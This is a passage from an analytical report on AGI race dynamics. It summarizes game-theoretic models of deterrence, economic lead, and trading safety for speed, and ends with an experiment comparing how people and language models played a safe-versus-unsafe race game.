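A false belief that an AI lead can overcome nuclear deterrence could be dangerous even if no state plans an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

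Mueller does not think war is the likely result. Leaders usually avoid large risks when they recognize them, and a major attack on American or Chinese AI facilities could bring devastating retaliation. Beijing might also prefer to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy it and use it better. Small cyberattacks and sabotage are harder to deter because the attacker may expect to remain anonymous, but they could escalate into a larger conflict.

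He groups the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. These can conflict. Sharing technology might calm a rival but also make it more capable, and preparing to retaliate could look like preparing to attack. Backup facilities and better methods for tracing cyberattacks are more promising because they protect a country without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this idea into a plan to make the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

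Mueller also advises a leading country whose rival already feels insecure not to exaggerate the military power AGI will bring. Even if the US government followed that advice, it could have trouble changing foreign perceptions, because AI companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to make the technology sound revolutionary.

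## Whether an economic lead could become permanent

Even if a country could not disarm its rival, its economy might grow so much larger that the rival could no longer afford to compete. Most forecasts put AI's economic effects far below what that would require. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates that AI will raise output by about 1 to 45 percent, in most cases over ten years. Even if one country gained 45 percent and its rival gained nothing, the ratio of its economy to its rival's would rise by only 45 percent.

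Those estimates assume that people still do part of the work. For AI that can do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by at least 45 percent a year. In less than 14 years, a country growing that fast would pull a hundredfold ahead of a rival growing at 3 percent. But the rival would fall behind only if it failed to get the same AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and models when a follower would catch up anyway.

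### How one gap feeds another

The model has a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how capable each side's AI is
- deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses it
- hardware, such as chips, data centers and power supply
- other capital, such as factories and machinery

Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. After a temporary head start, three equations govern how the gaps change each year (with some of the symbols simplified here):

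- change in technology gap = *f* × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = *g* × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap
- change in hardware gap = *h* × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The technology feedback, *f*, matters most. If *f* is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If *f* is positive, a technology lead widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The deployment and hardware feedbacks, *g* and *h*, are always negative in the simulations.

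The other three coefficients link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation, because a country learns only from the systems it runs.

The income gap depends on the technology, deployment and capital gaps. When investment responds quickly, the leader builds more factories to go with its better AI, which widens the income gap. Slow investment delays this widening but does not reverse the direction of the technology gap.

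### When a lead grows

With plenty of hardware, the follower catches up only if both of these conditions hold:

*f* + *g* < 0 and *f* × *g* > β × ρ.

The first condition fails if technology speeds its own growth strongly enough. The second compares the forces that close the two gaps, measured by *fg*, with the loop that widens them, measured by βρ. Suppose *f* and *g* are both −0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in three and a half years and *fg* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it can work even when the follower is good at copying.

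When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away by reinvesting its income. This happens if

β × μ > *f* × (*h* + μ).

Suppose *f* is −0.1 and *h* is −0.2. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with spending 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, the lead grows whenever β is above 0.1. If μ is 0.02, or 2 percent of GDP, the lead grows only if β is above 0.9. Cloud infrastructure received a few tenths of a percent of world output in 2025. At that level of investment, the lead would not grow at any value of β in the simulations. A shortage of chips can therefore hold a leader back or protect its lead, depending on how much it invests.

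### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the outcomes for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
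|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A hundredfold income gap after 20 years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the leader put 10 percent of its income into AI hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment.

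In the runs in the fourth column, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it barely changed how often the gap closed. Even a two-year lead fades if the forces that close gaps are stronger than those that widen them, while a three-month lead keeps growing if they are weaker. A government that believes the widening forces are stronger has reason to fight over a very small lead, because the first-mover advantage, A − B, would be large however narrowly it won.

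Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive technology feedback. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely produced such a gap, partly because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main force. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's essay on the report.

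### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulations drew *f* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws assumed that existing technology speeds up further progress. Given the ranges used for the other parameters, the gap grew in all of those runs. The follower caught up in a little over half of the remaining 37.5 percent.

Reweighting the results shows how much this choice matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive *f*, and 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. If the chance of a self-reinforcing technology lead is 25 percent, the chance of a hundredfold gap is therefore about 24 percent, rather than the 51 percent in the simulations as a whole. If the chance of such a lead is 10 percent, the figure is about 13 percent.

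The size of *f* matters as well as its sign. Suppose the leader starts with technology 65 percent better than the follower's, and every other feedback is switched off. If *f* is 0.05, the leader's technology is about four times as good after 20 years. If *f* is 0.10, it is 40 times as good, and if *f* is 0.12, about 250 times. Nearly half of the values drawn for *f* in the simulations are high enough to produce a hundredfold gap under these conditions. Sytsma's illustration of an intelligence explosion uses an *f* of 0.1, but the average positive value in the simulations is 0.25.

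At the top of the range, with *f* at 0.5, the same 65 percent lead would grow in 20 years into a ratio with almost 4,800 digits. No economy could get that far ahead, so the equations can describe only the early part of an explosion.

The derivation of that upper limit also has a problem. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation. The leader then adds about 0.5 to the technology gap each year. In the model, however, *f* multiplies the existing gap, so the leader adds 0.5 a year when the gap is 1 but 1.0 a year when it is 2. The estimate therefore supports a constant speed advantage, not one that keeps growing.

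A constant growth-rate advantage of 0.5 a year would still produce a hundredfold gap if it lasted about nine years. But the advantage would end when the follower automated its own research, and the measured lag between American and Chinese models is only months.

Copying may also speed up as the gap widens, as it does in Gan's model. Sytsma acknowledges that this would make growing gaps less common, and that a gap that would otherwise grow forever could level off at a large but finite size. If *f* starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the technology gap, the gap would level off at 2, leaving the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

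The simulations are still useful for comparing causes. They suggest that the ordinary economic advantages of being ahead, such as more data and more money to invest, seldom produce an overwhelming lead within 20 years. That result doesn't depend on how many draws assume an explosion.

### How well late intervention works

Sytsma also repeated the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and limit its access to hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to limit the spread of the leader's AI, for example by persuading other countries to adopt technical standards or purchasing rules that exclude it. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold.

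| Response | With an explosion | Without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Without an explosion, the leader's advantage depends on hardware and investment, both of which denial targets. With an explosion, the research itself drives the gap. Even when strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by about seven years on average without an explosion and about one year with one.

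The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because they have little effect on research. Strong denial lowers *f* by only 0.06, so an *f* of 0.25 falls to 0.19 and the explosion continues. A treaty or sabotage that stopped automated research altogether would be a much larger intervention than any Sytsma tested. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

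Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence for this is better with an explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and the difference between weak and strong denial was very large.

A follower may also be unable to carry out these policies. The United States can restrict China's access to chips because it and its allies control much of the supply chain. If China were the follower, it would have to find something comparable that the United States needed, such as critical minerals, and keep withholding it from a country with five times its income.

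### What the model leaves out

The model has only two blocs, so other countries cannot join the weaker side or sell it technology. It also leaves out trade in goods and services. A follower could become richer by buying cheap products and AI services from the leader, even while falling further behind, but it might then have less reason to build its own AI industry. Migration could widen the gap if skilled workers moved to the richer country.

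Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, which is equivalent to setting the danger cost, c, to zero in the RAND race model. A country that deploys AI faster than anyone else would probably be more exposed to accidents, and a serious accident could destroy its lead or make its citizens demand a slower pace.

Assuming that AI can do all human work may overstate the early value of deploying it. If some jobs still need people, adding more AI brings smaller gains until AI does most of the work. Sytsma shows that this would weaken the feedback loops involving deployment but would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

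The report's introduction describes falling behind as essentially permanent, but its conclusion says that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, because conditions can change and rivals can contest it. The conclusion fits the model better, because a coefficient that is positive today can turn negative when easy discoveries run out or a rival learns to copy faster.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

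Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that a country might come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He describes the essay as speculative.

Davidson's argument starts with labor. A country today can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot manufacture more workers. AI and robots would let it do so, and these new workers would produce the output needed to make even more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy became larger. Davidson notes, however, that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

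To illustrate the idea, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and *k* is a constant. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts at 150 and grows by 4.5 percent a year, while another starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent. After 20 years, the first is six times as large as the second. After 22 years, it is 51 times as large. Soon after that, the equation gives infinite output, so it too must break down at some point.

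When growth accelerates, the leading economy can pull further ahead even if the follower later takes the same path. At today's 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. Forethought calculates that if both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. Gan's model of AI research produced the same effect.

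This simple version leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the other three-quarters traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow that of the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest of the world without falling behind.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72 percent of world output. The same rise would give China about two-thirds.

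The British precedent is weaker than this suggests. Standard historical estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 1 percent in 1500, 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, so it rose eightfold only if the count starts well before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 it rose about threefold. The same increase would take the United States to only about half of world output and China to 43 percent.

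The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. By Davidson's argument, such a bloc could outgrow its rivals even if no member produced half alone. The size and unity of a country's alliance might then matter more than whether the country developed AGI a few months early. The members of an alliance also have to trust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split.

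No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson accepts that cutting these ties would be expensive, but he thinks a country might do so anyway if its economy was about to start doubling every year or faster. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have the same share of the total.

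### Whether the leader could stop copying

Davidson thinks the best objection to his conclusion is that AI advances diffuse to competitors, and this leaves him unsure. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, for example, even the performance graph it published helped others build similar systems.

Companies would also spread the technology because they make money by selling it. An American AI could provide the engineering for a German robot factory, which would supply the workers, machines and materials. The American and German companies would both profit, and the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place elsewhere unless the American government prevents it.

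According to Forethought, each sale of this kind also helps people in the buyer's country learn to make the technology themselves. The two companies have no reason to consider this, but it reduces the American share of future output. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many profitable deals and accept a poorer country in the short term. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. In Sytsma's terms, *f* might stay negative unless a government worked hard to make it positive.

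In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that copying happens at human speed. If AI makes progress a hundred times as fast in one country, engineers elsewhere still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product is obsolete.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, since starting with clues should be easier than starting from nothing. This helps only followers whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's. He conceded that a six-month lead in a very fast explosion might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI. But software progress would eventually slow, and Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and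 factories still took many years, Germany would have time to recover.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power companies such as ASML would have. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-place AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff or find another way to make ASML's machines. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the leader can build physical things, and there is no direct evidence about that yet.

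Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before a rival develops equally good AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it, the company's machinery would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson initially expected a doubling time of about a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion when the nine months ended. He later decided to start the calculation when AI software stops improving rapidly. The company would then have better AI to design its robots, which makes success more plausible, but he would still bet against it.

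Even a country whose economy outgrew the rest might lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology. Other countries would have good reason to resist this, and he leaves open whether a leader could take more than its share.

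### From wealth to power

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage does not necessarily mean the leader can compel other countries by force. Sam Winter-Levy made a similar point about nuclear deterrence in his reply to Davidson's essay. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither country. Davidson answered that an economy far ahead of all others would probably eventually develop the technology to overcome deterrence.

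If deterrence holds, even the sucker's payoff could include a larger economy than today's. A follower that grew by 3 percent a year would be 80 percent richer after 20 years, even if the leader's economy were by then a hundred times the size of the follower's.

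## Race models in which the winner takes everything

In the RAND model, each country either restrains or accelerates, and the danger cost is a fixed number. Other models let the racers choose how much safety to give up, so the danger depends on how hard they compete. Most of these models describe companies or unnamed teams, so they apply to a state only if its government can act like a single developer.

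### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level.

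The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. With probability *s* the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.

A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. On this scale, enmity is the first-mover advantage, A − B.

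The value of µ shows how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which makes up for the largest possible difference in capability if µ is 1, but only a quarter of it if µ is 4.

Suppose two teams race with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until neither can raise its expected payoff by cutting further.

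That point is easy to calculate. With *n* teams, a small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs ε/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = µ / (*en*).

If this value is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. In the example, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so they face a 50 percent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each, half of what they would expect with complete safety. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team's best choice for itself leaves both worse off.

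### Enmity, rivals and information

The calculation changes if the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is

*s* = capability / [1 + *e*(*n* − 1)],

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the two best teams, Δ, matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It would then get about *s* − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* by losing, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI is 30 percent likely to be safe. If the top two teams are equally capable, safety falls to zero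 at any positive level of enmity.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and five teams. The last three columns show the chance of disaster.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
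| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, but it helps least when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and µ at 1, as enmity disappears, the chance of disaster falls toward zero if capabilities are public, but only toward one-third if they are private. The risk remains in the private case because a weak team that took more care would lose to an even weaker, less careful one.

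Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard. They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common goals, since the importance of ability depends mostly on the technology and is harder to change.

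A winner-take-all prize does not necessarily mean that enmity is 1. The model treats disaster as the zero point, so enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. If a disaster costs each side D, then

*e* = (A − B) / (A + D).

With the winner-take-all prizes of 120 and 0 used earlier, enmity is 1 if a disaster is no worse than losing, 0.5 if a disaster has a payoff of −120, and 0.1 if it has a payoff of −1,080. A government that expects nothing for second place can therefore still have reason to be careful. The most dangerous belief is that a rival's victory would be about as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to its rival's success.

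### When the better team can lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead)),

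where e is the mathematical constant, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6, and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

Unlike enmity, which measures the value of victory, decisiveness is how reliably a better score brings victory. Even a winner-take-all prize creates little danger if cutting corners on safety hardly changes who wins. Both states choose complete safety as *m* approaches zero.

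Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the effect of information depends on decisiveness. Public knowledge of capabilities can calm a race by revealing that the states are far apart, or intensify it by revealing that they are close. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the second effect can dominate, making public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. In the case they plot, private knowledge becomes more dangerous once *m* drops below 6. Openness between the United States and China could therefore make their race either safer or more dangerous.

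They use the atomic bomb as an example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it was working fast and in secret. This fits the theory, but the United States had entered the Second World War in December 1941, which could explain the change just as well.

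States in the model can be uncertain about a rival, but their estimates are never systematically wrong, as US estimates were in the paper's example of the missile race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. A government misled by a rival's boasts might take risks that even private information would not justify.

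Decisiveness is probably high if AGI comes from improving existing methods, since each side then knows what extra effort will bring. It is lower if AGI requires a breakthrough that nobody can plan.

The danger also increases if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running unsafe tests before the race is over. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Suppose the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is 1. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half as much safety as before. In the example with two teams and µ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

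### Profits before the finish

A developer can also earn money before the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which each round brings a modest profit and the last brings a large prize. Players who ignore safety move faster and avoid its costs, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. In a simulated population, players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

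The length of the race determines whether the prize or the profits matter more. In one set of examples, the prize is 10,000 and each round offers a profit of 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters most. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and players care much more about the profits from each round. Safe strategies do better in long races, unless the risk of a setback is low and unsafe players seldom get caught. Expecting AGI soon can therefore have the same effect as expecting a larger prize.

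In a short race, two thresholds for the risk of a setback divide the outcomes. If unsafe players are *v* times as fast as safe ones, both players do better when both are safe if the risk is above

1 − 1/*v*.

But the population learns to be safe only if the risk is above

1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but unsafe players take over. They find that this zone grows when more teams compete.

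Let each player's payoff be 1 when both are safe, and let *p* be the risk of a setback. Ignoring the small profits along the way, the payoffs at 1.5 times the speed are R = 1, T = 3(1 − *p*), P = 1.5(1 − *p*) and S = 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33 and 67 percent, and a trust dilemma when it is higher. At 78 percent, a player needs to be 50 percent confident that its rival will be safe to justify being safe itself. The dilemma zone therefore combines a prisoner's dilemma with the part of the trust dilemma that is hardest to solve.

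The model assumes that the slower, careful player doesn't get the prize even if the faster one suffers a setback, which may make safety look worse than it is. If the surviving player could still win the prize, fear (P − S) at a 50 percent risk would fall from 0.75 to about 0.13, and a careful state would have much less to fear from a reckless rival.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm when the risk is below 33 percent, because both players gain more from speed. However, their measure of welfare counts only the players' own earnings, so it is no reason for bystanders to accept a 30 percent chance of an AI disaster.

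### More competitors and more ways to compete

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, the industry as a whole devotes more of them to speed, and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe rises.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company in this position races because others do. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's suicide region, but here companies enter the region because of the number of competitors.

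Giving each company more resources always speeds up the development of AGI. It can also make AGI safer if there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but it makes a catastrophe more likely if there are many. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a market with few companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, such a promise would not slow rivals down. This difference matters for governments considering a unilateral slowdown, but a state may find it harder than a company to make its promise credible to a foreign rival.

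Root adds choices that companies don't normally have. Root starts from the prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, but not if a wonder weapon or a first strike would prevent retaliation. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

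### A race without a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's increases.

Safety research and institutions improve at a steady speed, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the limit that current safety methods can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that race always go at top speed, while firms that pace advance only as fast as safety improves once they are level with each other and at the limit.

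The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety limit worth what it is actually worth:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The table uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, but keeps the hazard constant above the limit. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are multiples of each firm's initial rate of profit.

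| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

None of these cases is a prisoner's dilemma. When only racing is stable, both firms also earn more by racing. When both would earn more by pacing, pacing is stable too, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond before its rival builds a lead. The middle case resembles a trust dilemma. The payoffs leave out harm to the rest of society, so racing can suit both firms and still harm everyone else.

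Rivalry also has a different effect than in *Racing to the Precipice*. Raising β from 1 to 1.8 in this example makes each firm's progress hurt the other more, but it reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. When each side's gains mostly cancel out the other's, the two lose little by slowing down together, and the threat of a renewed race is a stronger deterrent.

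These results depend on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret until release. In the middle case above, pacing lasts only if neither firm can hide its progress for longer than a racing firm would take to raise its profits by about 70 percent while its rival stood still. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which is also part of Amodei's plan, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

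*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, shows that better monitoring can sometimes backfire. It considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race cannot go past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But when firms also doubt each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. This temptation disappears only when detection is fast enough.

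The two papers are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. But the reason for pacing would be much weaker if one country could use a lead to disarm the other.

### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test how players behave when a small lead wins everything. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a two-player race and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

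In each round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. A player also earns points in each round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner then risks losing everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The risk is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The loser gets no prize but keeps its points.

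This creates a strong temptation to cheat a little. In a nine-round race in the most dangerous version, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who is unsafe only once, against a rival who is always safe, can expect about 99 points, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The seven language models in the main comparison ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but its pattern of choices differed from that of people.

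The people also differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move. People were more likely to take risks when they were behind or after the opponent made an unsafe move. Among the models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly relied on the opponent's last move in a similar way. The others responded more to the stated risk or the score, or showed no clear pattern.

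Theory did not predict people's choices well either. A model of how strategies spread through a population predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's choices at those two risk levels. If leaders behaved similarly, a warning that AI is more dangerous than they thought might slow the race less than the theory suggests.

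But in the game, unlike in the AI race between states, only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player never has to fear the other's accident. The game therefore lacks the shared danger that makes restraint attractive in RAND's model. The players also can't negotiate, inspect each other or consult advisers, and they always know the score. The human results are some evidence that people in a race copy a rival's risks, but they are weak evidence about how much danger a government would accept.

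The language models' results are even weaker evidence about how states would behave. Pham and colleagues found that telling a model to play as a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Anyone who used language models to simulate Washington and Beijing could therefore get a cautious race or a reckless one by changing the model or a line of its instructions. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison.

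## What changes when the prize is shared

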